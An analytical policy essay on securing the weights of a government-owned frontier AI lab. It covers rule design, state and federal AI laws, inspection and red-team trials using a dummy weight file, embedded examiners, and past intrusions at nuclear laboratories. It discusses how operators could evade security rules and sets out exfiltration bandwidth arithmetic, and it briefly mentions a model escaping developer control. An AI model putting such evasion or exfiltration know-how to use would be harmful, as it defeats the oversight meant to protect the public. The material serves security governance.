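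The new order would matter most to an AI lab if the government classified the weights, because the assets it lists for protection are nuclear material, other dangerous materials and classified matter.

### One rule written three ways

Suppose the government wants to control who may copy the weights. It could write the rule in any of these forms.

| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive | No more than 20 named employees may copy weight files. Two of them must approve each copy, and the system must record their names and the destination. |
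| Outcome-based | The operator must prevent all unauthorised copying of the weights, including by the most capable foreign intelligence services. |
| Mixed | The operator must prevent all unauthorised copying by such attackers. It must also follow the 20-person and two-approval rules, unless a federal test shows that another measure works at least as well. |

An operator could follow the prescriptive rule and still defeat its purpose. It could give researchers a program that copies files for them under the account of one of the 20 employees, or decide that a compressed version of the model is a new file and not a copy. Even if the operator is honest, the employees might start approving requests without reading them because there are too many. If 1,000 researchers each requested three copies a day, and each copy needed two approvals, the 20 employees would have to give 6,000 approvals a day,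 or 300 each. At one minute per approval, that would take each employee five hours.

The outcome-based rule closes those loopholes because disguised copies still count as copies, but the operator may break it without anyone noticing. An operator could underestimate spies' skill in its risk analysis, conclude that its existing defences are good enough, and never learn that it was wrong. It could also authorise nearly everyone to copy the weights, so that very little copying counts as unauthorised.

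The Energy Secretary's 1999 order on copying at Los Alamos was a rule of this kind, but the laboratory still left many USB ports open. A rule requiring a lock on every port would have been easier to check, but it would not have stopped someone from photographing a screen.

The government can make an outcome easier to check by turning it into a test. For example, it might give a team an ordinary researcher's account for 30 days and fail the operator if the team removes more than 1 per cent of the weights. The operator could still cheat by watching its network more closely during the test.

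Under the mixed rule, the government can punish a missing approval without proving a theft, and the operator cannot defend an obvious gap by pointing out that no specific measure covered it. The operator's easiest way around the rule is to meet the two minimum requirements and do little else, hoping the government never enforces the broader duty. It might also win approval for an alternative on one small system and then use that alternative everywhere, so the approval should name the machines it covers.

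A standard that combines specific measures with a general duty looks best against covert copying. Inspectors can check the specific measures immediately, and the general duty covers attacks that the drafters did not foresee. The old fence rule similarly set exact dimensions but let operators use a different fence if they could prove it worked as well.

### RAND's comparison of other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how American industries that hold dangerous or sensitive assets come to adopt common security standards. The RAND team counted seven sets of rules, although its overview lists eight, and conducted 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The table gives six of the cases.

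| Who must comply | How the rules work | A problem in practice |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk chemical plants | Each plant plans how to meet 18 security goals | Officials left the cyber guidance unrevised for more than a decade |
| Contractors with classified information | Detailed procedures | A company can avoid them by turning down classified work |
| Defence contractors with sensitive information | Cyber standards written into contracts | Audits found basic safeguards missing at firms that had vouched for themselves |
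| Health care organisations | Some fixed rules, some based on each organisation's risks | The number of investigators fell to 60 at one point, for over a million organisations |
| Businesses that handle payment cards | Detailed rules, with alternatives allowed | Some scanning tools used for certification missed known flaws |
| Electricity companies | Industry drafts standards and government enforces them | The standards left out some recommended cyber practices |

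Mitch and colleagues found no single best type of rule. Prescriptive rules are clear and consistent, and one security manager said in an interview that this made the rules on classified information easier to follow. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid. A cybersecurity expert warned that organisations may complete a checklist and assume they are secure.

Flexible rules suit organisations that differ from one another. A chemical plant may need a perimeter fence, while a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building would do better to control entry to that building than to fence its campus. But flexible rules also let an organisation spend too little on security, so an official has to review its plans, and small organisations often lack the staff to write good plans.

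A single government AI lab would avoid some of these difficulties. Officials would review one detailed plan instead of thousands, and a frontier lab's operator could afford security specialists. The government could also write more precise rules than an industry regulator, because it would know the lab's buildings, machines and work. It would still need people who understood the technology well enough to find mistakes in the plan.

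The team also compared four ways to govern private AI developers. It rated mandatory government standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also as the most burdensome for industry. It gave a middle rating to requiring developers to meet standards before federal agencies can use their models. An industry certification scheme came next, and voluntary cooperation last. Companies could refuse to run a government lab, just as developers could refuse to take part in the federal-use scheme. If the rules were too strict, the government might find no qualified operator willing to bid.

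These ratings are the team's own judgements. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little public data on how well organisations resisted attacks to show which approach produces the best security. Some federal experts were also reluctant to talk during the change of administration in early 2025, and the team interviewed few current employees of AI labs. Their study is therefore more useful for predicting whether an operator will comply than whether compliance will prevent espionage.

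### What the law already requires

Some laws require a developer to publish a security plan, while others require it to actually protect the weights. A developer can satisfy the first kind with a weak plan, as long as it describes the plan honestly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and to do what they publish. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers security. These duties are binding, but the developer decides how strong its protection should be. Anthropic weakened its policy on insiders in 2025, and a developer could generally do the same under these laws if it published the new wording.

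Illinois appears to go further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that, from 1 January 2027, developers covered by the Act must adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access to weights. The Act's effect will depend on how strong these safeguards must be, since one as basic as a password would not keep out a foreign intelligence service.

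States have limited power over the federal government's own operations, so it is uncertain whether any of these laws would apply to a federally owned lab. Putting the duty in the lab's contract would be safer.

In an order on advanced AI signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out a compulsory licence for new models, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Participating developers will receive protection for their secrets, but the order left the safeguards for weights to be settled later. Those safeguards are for models that companies lend to the government, so they would not force a company to protect the weights on its own servers.

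The National Security Agency's director helps set the secret test for which models the order covers, and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposes using existing federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The same criticism could apply to an AI lab if one federal official both approved the operator's security plan and accepted the remaining risks. The Energy Department's new order partly addresses this by having headquarters staff and government lawyers review plans too. If the AI lab were a federally funded research centre, a different centre would have to assess it.

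Defence contractors already have to meet cybersecurity standards when they hold certain sensitive defence information. Contractors with classified information face stricter rules and can lose the clearance they need for the work. These rules would cover model weights only if the government placed them in one of those categories. Otherwise, an operator could hold the country's most capable model under weaker federal rules than those for classified documents.

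The history of the electricity grid suggests that a published promise is not enough. For years the industry's reliability standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them. According to Mitch and colleagues, the industry's own standards body asked for legal powers, and Congress provided them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

### Rules that go out of date

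Officials may take so long to write a security rule that attackers have changed their methods by the time it takes effect. Golden (2023), in *DOE O 473.1A Physical Protection Program*, reports that a team began work on the 2021 physical protection order in June 2019, met for more than two years and received over 2,500 comments. Sites then had a year to comply, so the whole process took about 38 months. If officials had started on the first day of a five-year contract, the rule would have been fully in force for only the last 22 months.

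The rules for chemical plants are a worse example. The Department of Homeland Security published its guidance on them in 2009, and government auditors reported in 2020 that it had not reviewed or updated the cybersecurity part in more than ten years. Some plants no longer found it relevant. Congress let the underlying law expire in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the rules.

AI makes security rules go out of date faster. The Energy Department approved its cyber order in April 2024. By June 2026, models such as Claude Mythos could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, and Mondaq gives this capability as the reason for the White House order. A deadline for fixing software flaws that was reasonable in 2024 could be far too late if an attacker's model can exploit them within hours.

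A list of approved security software may be out of date within months, but a limit on how many people can copy the weights makes sense whatever software the lab uses. The government could therefore put the lasting rules in the contract and the technical details in the security plan, which is much easier to change because only the operator and federal officials need to agree. The cyber order already requires officials to update their list of risks every three months.

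A contract can also refer to an outside standard and adopt later versions automatically. The 2021 and 2026 security orders both do this for the laws and standards they cite. An AI lab's contract could do the same with a future SL5 standard, but whoever maintained the standard could then impose large costs on the government without its agreement.

The 2026 changes show that the department can move quickly, since Fermilab's contract included the new security order 13 days after its approval. However, the order gave operators more freedom, and they would probably resist a stricter one. Frequent changes also cause confusion. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024) set rules on clearances, foreign ownership and security incidents in December 2024, and the department covered the same subjects again in the August 2026 order.

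A process that makes security rules easy to update also makes them easy to weaken. To prevent this, the contract could let one federal official tighten a rule immediately but require a second official's agreement to relax it. The second official would come from outside the office that wants the lab's next model.

### Requiring SL5 before anyone has achieved it

Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier lab can do its normal work at SL5, and the SL5 Task Force's design is still a draft. If a contract required SL5 from the first day, the operator would have to stop work or ask for exemptions. A lab with 30 exemptions could comply with every remaining rule and still have weights that are easy to steal.

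The government could instead start with the weights that are easiest to isolate. Engineers constantly use the weights of the model they are training, but they may not need last year's model for months. The contract could require SL5 isolation for stored weights immediately, and SL3 for training at first, rising to SL4 by a fixed date. Under the cyber order's conditional authorisations, an official could let a training cluster run on condition that the operator added specific defences by that date.

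Whether SL5 is worth having also depends on how much it slows the lab down. Suppose the lab is 12 months ahead of a rival state, and working at SL5 would delay its next model by 8 months. Its lead would shrink to 4 months. Without SL5, it would keep the full 12 months if nobody stole the weights, but would lose the whole lead if the rival did. If *p* is the chance of a theft that SL5 would have prevented, the average lead without SL5 is

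12 × (1 − *p*) months

This falls below 4 months when *p* is greater than two-thirds. If SL5 caused only a 3-month delay, it would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above one-quarter. In general, SL5 is worthwhile when *p* exceeds the delay divided by the lead.

The calculation is based only on the government's lead over its rival. A government would accept a longer delay if it also worried about what a thief might do with the model, and a shorter one if it expected its rival to catch up without stealing anything.

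Neither the delay nor the chance of theft is known, but the delay is easier to measure. The government could have a small team train a modest model under SL5 conditions while another team trained the same model under ordinary ones, and compare how long each took. The result might not hold for a much larger model, particularly one trained across several sites. It would still be a better basis for setting a deadline than the operator's own estimate, since the operator would gain from exaggerating the delay.

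## Federal inspection and adversarial testing

A rule about who may copy the weights has little force if only the operator knows whether anyone follows it. Inspection gives the government its own evidence. An inspector can find an open port or a missing approval before anyone steals the weights, so officials can cut the operator's fee or demand a fix without waiting for a theft they might never discover.

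### How often inspectors would need to visit

In the earlier example, the second-approval rule cost the operator $9.3 million a year in research. An operator that expected the smallest first-degree fee cut would enforce the rule only if it thought it had about a 90 per cent chance of being caught. Suppose one surprise visit has a 30 per cent chance of revealing that staff skip the approvals. Four visits a year raise the chance to 76 per cent, and seven raise it to 92 per cent. If the operator stood to lose its whole $40 million fee, one visit a year would be enough. A government that wants to avoid heavy penalties therefore has to inspect more often.

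The arithmetic assumes that each visit is an independent chance to find the problem. If inspectors always look at the same server, the seventh visit will reveal little that the first did not.

Once inspectors have put a weakness in writing, the operator also can't claim ignorance of it, which matters because fee cuts and fines can both depend on what the operator knew. The federal officials who receive the report can't claim ignorance either, and if they refuse to pay for the repair, the operator can cite their refusal later in its own defence.

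### From notice to corrective plan

The Energy Department has inspectors at headquarters, separate from the officials who run each site. An assessment of an AI lab could follow the same broad steps as one at a nuclear plant.

The inspectors first decide on the scope, for example every system that can read the weights, and tell the operator when they will come and which records and people they need. Notice gives the operator time to arrange escorts and gather documents, but also to fix lapses before the inspectors arrive. With two weeks' notice of a one-week visit, the operator could enforce the second-approval rule for those three weeks and ignore it for the other 49, losing about $540,000 in research that year instead of $9.3 million.

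Inspectors can defeat this trick by checking the whole year's records, provided the government keeps its own copy of the logs. They need surprise visits mainly to catch habits that leave no record, such as holding a locked door open for a colleague.

Next, they compare the operator's security plan with the directives in its contract, and then with what happened. They can't read every record, so they take a sample. If 2 per cent of file transfers lacked a second approval, a random sample of 50 would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 200 would have a 98 per cent chance. The inspectors have to draw the sample themselves, because an operator that chose the records could leave out the bad ones.

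Documents can't show whether a safeguard works, so the inspectors also run performance tests. They might ask an administrator to attempt an unapproved copy while they watch, or disconnect a monitoring system and time the response. At nuclear sites, the most elaborate tests are force-on-force exercises, in which a team plays armed attackers against the site's guards. Red-teaming is the equivalent for computer networks.

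The inspectors then show the operator a draft of their findings so that it can correct factual errors. A useful finding identifies the requirement, the evidence that the operator broke it, and the harm that could follow. Inspectors should list violations separately from suggestions, since only a violation can justify a fine.

Finally, the operator proposes a corrective plan with a deadline and a named person responsible for each repair. The plan has to address the cause of the failure. If researchers skip approvals because nobody is available to approve transfers at night, retraining them will achieve little. Federal officials approve the plan. Inspectors then return to repeat the failed test, because ordering a repair does not guarantee it, as the open ports at Los Alamos showed.

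### The leaked test at Y-12

On 27 August 2012, a month after protesters broke into the Y-12 uranium plant, inspectors from the Energy Department's Office of Health, Safety and Security began examining the site's security organisation. They planned practical exercises and a written test of the guards' knowledge. Two days later, the day before the guards were to take the test, a departmental security official found a copy in a patrol car, according to Security Magazine's *Report Blames DOE for Compromised Security Test at Y-12* (2012). The department cancelled the test and rewrote it.

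The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that many of the guards had received the questions and answers in advance. A federal official had sent the test by encrypted email to "trusted agents", who are told about a test beforehand because the inspectors need their help. He asked them whether the questions suited Y-12.

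Security Magazine reports that the federal security official at Y-12 said he was not qualified to review the test. The test went instead to B&W Y-12, the site's operator, which forwarded it to a manager at WSI Oak Ridge, the guard company. Although it was labelled a test, WSI officials treated it as a training aid. They mentioned it at guard supervisors' daily meetings and distributed it to captains, lieutenants and ordinary officers.

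The email contained no instructions for keeping the test secret, and the department's order on trusted agents did not specifically mention knowledge tests. B&W Y-12 later wrote to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General to correct any impression that one of its managers routinely gave guards tests in advance. The manager had said that the test went to the guard force's management so that they could check the questions. Some of those involved may therefore have thought they were doing nothing wrong. But if the inspectors had used the leaked test, the guards' scores would have shown only how well they had studied the answers.

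The inspector general's office partly blamed the leak on the policy of relying on the contractor's own controls, which, according to Security Magazine, it described as "eyes on, hands off". It saw a more fundamental problem in federal overseers' lack of detailed security knowledge and close involvement. The department's management denied that the policy had contributed to the leak but agreed to protect tests better at all its sites. The Office of Health, Safety and Security objected that the recommended oversight would cost more than it was worth.

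The evidence supports the inspector general's point about expertise. If the federal official at Y-12 had been able to review the questions, nobody would have needed to send them to the contractor. The case against the wider policy is weaker, because one clear sentence in the email might have prevented the leak.

The department learned of the leak by luck, because somebody left a paper copy where an inspector could see it. Otherwise the guards would probably have scored well, and the department would have been falsely reassured a month after intruders reached the outside of the building that held its bomb-grade uranium. An inspection that the operator can prepare for in this way may be worse than none, because officials who trust the result will stop looking for problems.

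A knowledge test can still work after a leak if it draws on enough questions. The inspectors could write 300, ask the operator to check them all for accuracy, and choose 30 at random on the morning of the test. Even with a leak, a guard who had learned all 300 answers would know the job. The inspectors could also vary the wording slightly in each reviewer's copy, so that a leaked page would show whose copy it came from.

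A simulated attack on a network is harder to prepare with the operator's help, because defenders who know the date or route will watch for it. At least one person at the lab must still be able to stop the exercise if it threatens to damage a training run. That person should have no part in the defence and should receive written instructions about what to keep secret and from whom. The operator's executives could know that a test will happen during the year, but not when.

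The operator needs to know the standard it has to meet. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes a similar distinction for federal reviews of AI models before release. She notes that the government has long published technical thresholds in export rules, such as encryption strength, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For weights, the contract could state how much of a file the attackers must remove for the operator to fail, while their starting point stays secret.

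### Contractors that vouched for themselves

Without inspection, the government has to rely on self-attestation, a contractor's own word that it complies. The record of defence contractors is discouraging. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general examined a selection of contractors holding sensitive but unclassified defence information. Some did not require a second proof of identity at login, enforce strong passwords or fix known weaknesses, though their contracts required all three.

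The inspector general did not choose the contractors at random, so the audit can't show how common these failings were. It does show that a contractor can promise to follow a detailed federal standard and still lack protections that an auditor could check in an afternoon. A manager may sign a statement of compliance in good faith after reading a policy that requires strong passwords, without testing whether the system rejects weak ones.

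The Defense Department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began writing into new contracts in November 2025. Contractors with the least sensitive information can still assess themselves. Many with more sensitive information need a certificate from an accredited private assessor, and the department's original schedule made this a regular condition of new contracts from November 2026. At the highest level, the government assesses contractors itself.

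The highest level would be the closest match for a government AI lab. But a certificate lasts three years, and an AI lab may replace most of its computers and software in that time. The contractor also hires its own assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient.

State laws are beginning to require similar checks of AI developers. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. A compliance auditor can establish that a developer followed the law and its own plan, but not that a capable attacker would have failed.

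### A trial with a dummy weight file

The government could test the protection of weights directly by asking a red team to steal a worthless file. The file would contain random numbers but match real weights in size, format and naming style. The operator would keep it on the same servers as the real weights, under the same access rules and monitoring. A hidden pattern in the numbers would let the team prove it had removed the file and help investigators trace any stray copies.

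Most of the operator's staff should not know which file is the dummy. If they did, they could guard it with special care or ignore signs that it was being transferred. The testing team would have to agree in advance never to open or copy the real weights.

RAND advises labs to assume that a tenth of a weight file is useful, so the team could succeed by removing a tenth of the dummy file. A tenth of a one-terabyte file is 100 gigabytes, which would take about 22 hours to send over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second. Under the much stricter limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, the team could send only 288 megabytes, about 0.03 per cent of the file, in a 30-day test. It would then have to find a way around the limit, perhaps through a forgotten cable or a backup drive.

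A single attempt from the internet would reveal little if the first firewall stopped the team. The government would learn more by running several trials and giving the team a better starting position each time.

| Where the team starts | Attacker it imitates | What a successful theft would show |
|---|---|---|
| The public internet | An outside hacker | A complete route from outside to the weights |
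| An ordinary researcher's account | A bribed employee, or a thief with a stolen password | Normal access is enough to get the file out |
| An administrator's account | A spy service that has already broken in | Limits on copying fail once an intruder has high privileges |
| A machine next to the stored weights, already under the team's control | A state that has tampered with a supplier's equipment | The last barrier does not hold by itself |

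The later starting positions let a modest team imitate part of what a stronger attacker could do. The team may not find a secret flaw in a chip, but the government can assume that a state has found one and test whether the remaining defences hold. This fits RAND's idea of independent layers of defence.

The officials running the trial should record both whether the file left and whether the operator noticed the attempt. If the file did not leave but no alarm sounded, the barrier worked but the monitoring failed, and an attacker with more time could have kept trying. If an alarm sounded and the file still left, someone responded too slowly or misread the warning, as guards did at Y-12.

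If the team removes the file, the government has proof that at least one route exists, and the operator can't dismiss it as theoretical. This does not prove that anyone has used the route before, but it should prompt a search of old logs for signs of the same method. The government might reasonably halt work on the machines involved until the operator closes the route.

If the team doesn't remove the file, the government knows only that these people, with these tools, did not succeed in the time they had. Even if each attempt had a 9.5 per cent chance of success, 30 separate attempts would all fail one time in 20. An attacker with the same chance per attempt would have a 63 per cent chance of getting in within ten tries.

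That calculation applies only to attackers no better than the red team. Ten people working for 30 days put in 300 days of labour. If the 1,000 specialists assumed in the draft SL5 standard worked 230 days a year for three years, they would put in 690,000 days, or 2,300 times as much. They could also bribe employees, threaten their families or break into a chip supplier, which a government team could not do to real people and companies.

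A pass is still useful if officials describe it narrowly. For example, they can report that the team, working from a researcher's account, could not remove a tenth of the file in 30 days, which a later team can check. The same result can't support the much larger claim that the lab meets SL5.

Frequent tests also create a danger that staff will mistake a real attack for an exercise, and an intruder might choose to strike during a test. A small control group outside the operator's security team should therefore know every account and machine the red team is using. When an alarm sounds, the operator should respond as though the attack were real, and the control group should step in only if the response would do serious damage.

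### Examiners inside the lab

An AI lab can change a great deal in the months between yearly inspections. Several proposals in 2026 would put outside examiners inside AI companies for longer periods. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

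Amodei went further on 30 November and proposed a law providing for independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. OpenAI had apparently begun to carry out its pledge by then, since Zvi's *AI #195*, published on 19 November, refers to the company's "new somewhat embedded evaluators".

In September, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House office handling the matter has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

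The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations told the Senate in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can decide which rooms they enter and ask them to leave when they become inconvenient.

Bills in Congress would require outside checks but differ on who would do them. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would embed government evaluators inside AI companies. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, nearly a third of a five-year operating contract.

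Anthropic has drafted a bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. The government could ask a court to block a model only if the model might soon cause great harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from the developer's control.

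Most of these proposals focus on what a model might do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper that circulated on 17 November, addresses the protection of model weights more explicitly. It proposes embedding a team of federal examiners at each company developing the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. The examiners would check that safeguards matched a model's risk and protected it from theft and misuse.

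The paper's precedents include federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, and the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff work inside weapons factories and watch production. The comparison suits a government AI lab, although an examiner there couldn't measure a faulty part as a factory inspector can. The examiner would spend much of the day reading logs and asking why an engineer needed a particular permission.

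Having examiners continuously on site would also make it harder to comply only during inspections. An examiner with a 5 per cent chance each week of noticing that staff were skipping second approvals would have a 93 per cent chance of noticing within a year. In the earlier example, that would make the smallest first-degree fee cut effective without seven separate visits.

The federal government could place examiners in a lab it owned without a new law, by writing their access into the operating contract from the first day. That access could include the right to enter any room, read any log and interview staff without a manager present. Making the examiners independent of the agency that sponsored the lab would be harder, because that agency would be waiting for the lab's next model.

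The examiners would also need a way to act on what they found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools to support them (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)). At a government lab, an examiner might be able to suspend a suspicious transfer of weights for 24 hours while a senior official decides what to do. Suspending a legitimate transfer would delay the lab by a day, but a report at the end of the month might come long after the weights had left.

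### Finding qualified examiners

An official at Y-12 could not review a guard test, and a training cluster would be even harder to review. To inspect one, the government would need people who understand AI systems, network security and espionage, and federal pay rules would make them hard to recruit.

Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He has an interest in this argument, because his American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review new models. But his point about clearances applies strongly to a lab with classified weights, where an evaluator without a clearance might not be allowed inside.

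A mixed team could help. Federal employees would lead it and make the formal findings, and cleared specialists from other national laboratories or private firms would supply the technical skill. The specialists' employers should not be bidding to run the lab, because a bidder would gain from finding fault with the current operator.

The contract must also settle what happens if the examiners fall behind. Gottheimer's bill gives the NSA 30 days for a review, extendable by another 30, and lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects developers from endless delay, but an operator with the same protection could simply wait for an understaffed inspectorate to run out of time. If the contract stopped work until the examiners had finished, everyone waiting for the model would press them to hurry. The government could reduce both problems by setting a deadline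 for reviewing routine changes and requiring a completed inspection, however long it took, before the operator moved weights to a new site or system.

### Who chooses and pays the examiners

An evaluator that depends on a company for access or future work has a reason to avoid offending it. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

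In November, a panel of experts appointed by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or technical competence. It also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which now choose their own. Assigning auditors would do more than licensing to directly address the pressure that Saurous described, because auditors would no longer need to please the company they audit to get more work. They would still need the company's cooperation during the audit.

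The government reimburses the operator of a government-owned lab for its costs, so it would bear the cost of an audit even if the operator paid the auditor. An operator that chose its own auditor would therefore have little reason to consider price, and it would have a strong incentive to choose a lenient one. A federal office outside the sponsoring agency should choose the auditor instead.

Job prospects can also influence an examiner. AI security is a small profession, and someone who inspects a company this year may hope to work there next year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues for independent checks on developers' claims. By the time it appeared, one of Ziosi's dozen co-writers had moved to Anthropic and one of the paper's advisers had moved to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either move affected the paper, but the moves show how few people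 have the relevant knowledge and how readily companies hire them.

The government could bar examiners from working for the operator or its owners for two years after they leave the job. A longer ban would offer more protection but deter more applicants. The government could also move examiners to another post every two years, before they become friends with the lab's staff and find it awkward to report them. But if a new examiner takes six months to learn the lab's systems, that would take up a quarter of each posting.

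Officials who oversee the lab may also prefer not to hear bad news. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies must publish the results of the government's voluntary model reviews or say who took part. Examiners at a government lab could not publish a list of weaknesses, but they could send each serious finding to an inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress at the same time as they send it to the sponsor. The government could also publish the number of overdue repairs, which would embarrass a slow operator without revealing the weaknesses themselves.

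### When inspectors' access helps a thief

Every examiner with access to the weights is another person a foreign intelligence service can recruit. Giving eight resident examiners access to the room where staff can read the weights would raise RAND's suggested limit of 50 people to 58, a 16 per cent increase.

Most examiners would not need access to the model weights. An examiner checking who copied a weight file needs the access log, and one checking the limit on outgoing data needs to see the hardware and measure the traffic. Evaluators who test a model's behaviour can send it questions through the same restricted software that most researchers use. The government could therefore give examiners the right to enter every room and read every log without giving them accounts that can read or copy weights. On the rare occasions when an examiner had to open a weight file, a member of the lab's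 staff could operate the computer while the examiner watched.

Examiners should work on computers that stay in the building, because a laptop that moves between the lab and an outside office could carry malicious software in and files out. An outside evaluation firm would also have to secure its own accounts, since the reported misuse of Mythos Preview began with a contractor's access.

An inspection report can be dangerous even if the inspectors never access the weights. It may list the servers with weak monitoring, the employees who can bypass a second approval and the dates by which the operator expects to fix each problem. A red team's notes are more dangerous because they may contain complete instructions for removing the dummy file, and the same steps would work on the real one until the operator closed the route. The government should protect both documents at least as well as the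 weights and store them on a separate system from the weights, so that breaking into one system would not automatically give an intruder access to the other.

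## Cyber intrusions at nuclear laboratories and what followed for their operators

Hackers have repeatedly broken into the computer networks of contractor-run nuclear sites. These cases resemble a theft of model weights more than the Y-12 break-in does, because the attackers worked remotely and left the original files in place. Three operators ran the sites in the four cases below, and none is known to have lost its contract as a result.

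### Four intrusions

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, run by the University of Tennessee and Battelle, disclosed an intrusion in December 2007. The attack used seven phishing emails, according to CRN's *Cyber Thieves Attack Oak Ridge Lab*. The hackers got into an unclassified database of people who visited the laboratory between 1990 and 2004. The laboratory's director told staff in a memo that the attack seemed to be part of a coordinated attempt on laboratories and other institutions across the country, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lab visitor info may have been accessed* (2007).

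Phishing worked at Oak Ridge again in April 2011. Popular Science (2011) reported that attackers sent about 530 emails that appeared to come from human resources, and that 57 employees clicked the link. Malware infected only two machines at first. It used an Internet Explorer flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed, according to SC Media's *Department of Energy-funded lab silenced by APT attack*.

The emails began arriving on 7 April (Route Fifty, 2011), and administrators noticed trouble on a server on 11 April. They cut the whole laboratory off from the internet on 15 April, after finding that the software had tried to send data out. It was still offline ten days later, according to eWeek.

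Oak Ridge National Laboratory said it lost a few megabytes of data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* gives the loss as about one gigabyte and lists China as the suspected sponsor. Threatpost reported that officials said the attack had targeted business systems and that the laboratory's supercomputer was apparently unaffected.

Oak Ridge reacted fairly quickly, but a thief could have stolen a model in the four days between the first emails and the first sign of trouble. In that time, a connection limited to 10 megabits per second can carry 432 gigabytes, more than four times the 100 gigabytes that make up the useful tenth of a one-terabyte weight file.

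In November 2023, hackers stole personnel records from Idaho National Laboratory, a centre for reactor research, without entering its network. The records were in Oracle HCM, an external, federally approved human resources system, according to the laboratory's *November 2023 data breach update* (2023). The Record's *More than 45,000 affected by cyberattack on Idaho nuclear research lab* reported that they covered 45,047 employees, former employees, spouses and dependents. Dark Reading's *Idaho National Nuclear Lab Targeted in Major Data Breach* (2023) reported that the stolen data included bank details and Social Security numbers.

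Vumetric's *U.S. nuclear research lab data breach impacts 45,000 people* (2023) quotes the laboratory as saying that the hackers had reached only a test environment. Engineers use such environments to try out changes and may guard them less closely than live systems, but this one held real people's records. An AI lab would run the same risk if it left a copy of the weights on a test server.

Idaho National Laboratory learned of the theft within about a day. The hacktivist group SiegedSec claimed responsibility and leaked the data, according to *Idaho National Laboratory data breach impacted 45,047 individuals* (Paganini, 2023), whereas a spy service would have kept the theft secret.

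The fourth case involves the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, where Honeywell Federal Manufacturing & Technologies makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. In July 2025 attackers around the world began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The Energy Department said the attacks began affecting it on 18 July, and the NNSA confirmed on 22 July that it was a victim. The news site CSO later reported that hackers had breached the Kansas City plant. Its unnamed source said National Security Agency staff were there by early August, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*.

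Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. ExecutiveBiz's *Hackers Exploit Microsoft SharePoint Flaws to Breach KCNSC* reports that Microsoft linked the worldwide attacks to Chinese state groups, while CSO's source thought Russians might have carried out the KCNSC breach. The security company Resecurity believes Chinese groups developed the method and Russian criminals reused it once it became public.

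The date of the intrusion is also unclear, and it affects how much blame the operator deserves. Microsoft issued a fix on 8 July, but hackers found a way around it, according to ProPublica, and stronger fixes followed on 19 July. If the attackers breached the plant on 18 July, Honeywell had no reliable fix to install. Slashdot's summary dates the intrusion to August, when a working fix had been available for at least 13 days.

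In the table, "not stated" marks points that the press reports and official statements leave open.

| | Oak Ridge, 2007 | Oak Ridge, 2011 | Idaho, 2023 | Kansas City, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Phishing | Phishing and a browser flaw | A supplier's test system, method not stated | SharePoint flaws |
| What they took | Possibly visitors' personal data | Between a few megabytes and a gigabyte, contents not stated | Personal data on 45,047 people | Not stated |
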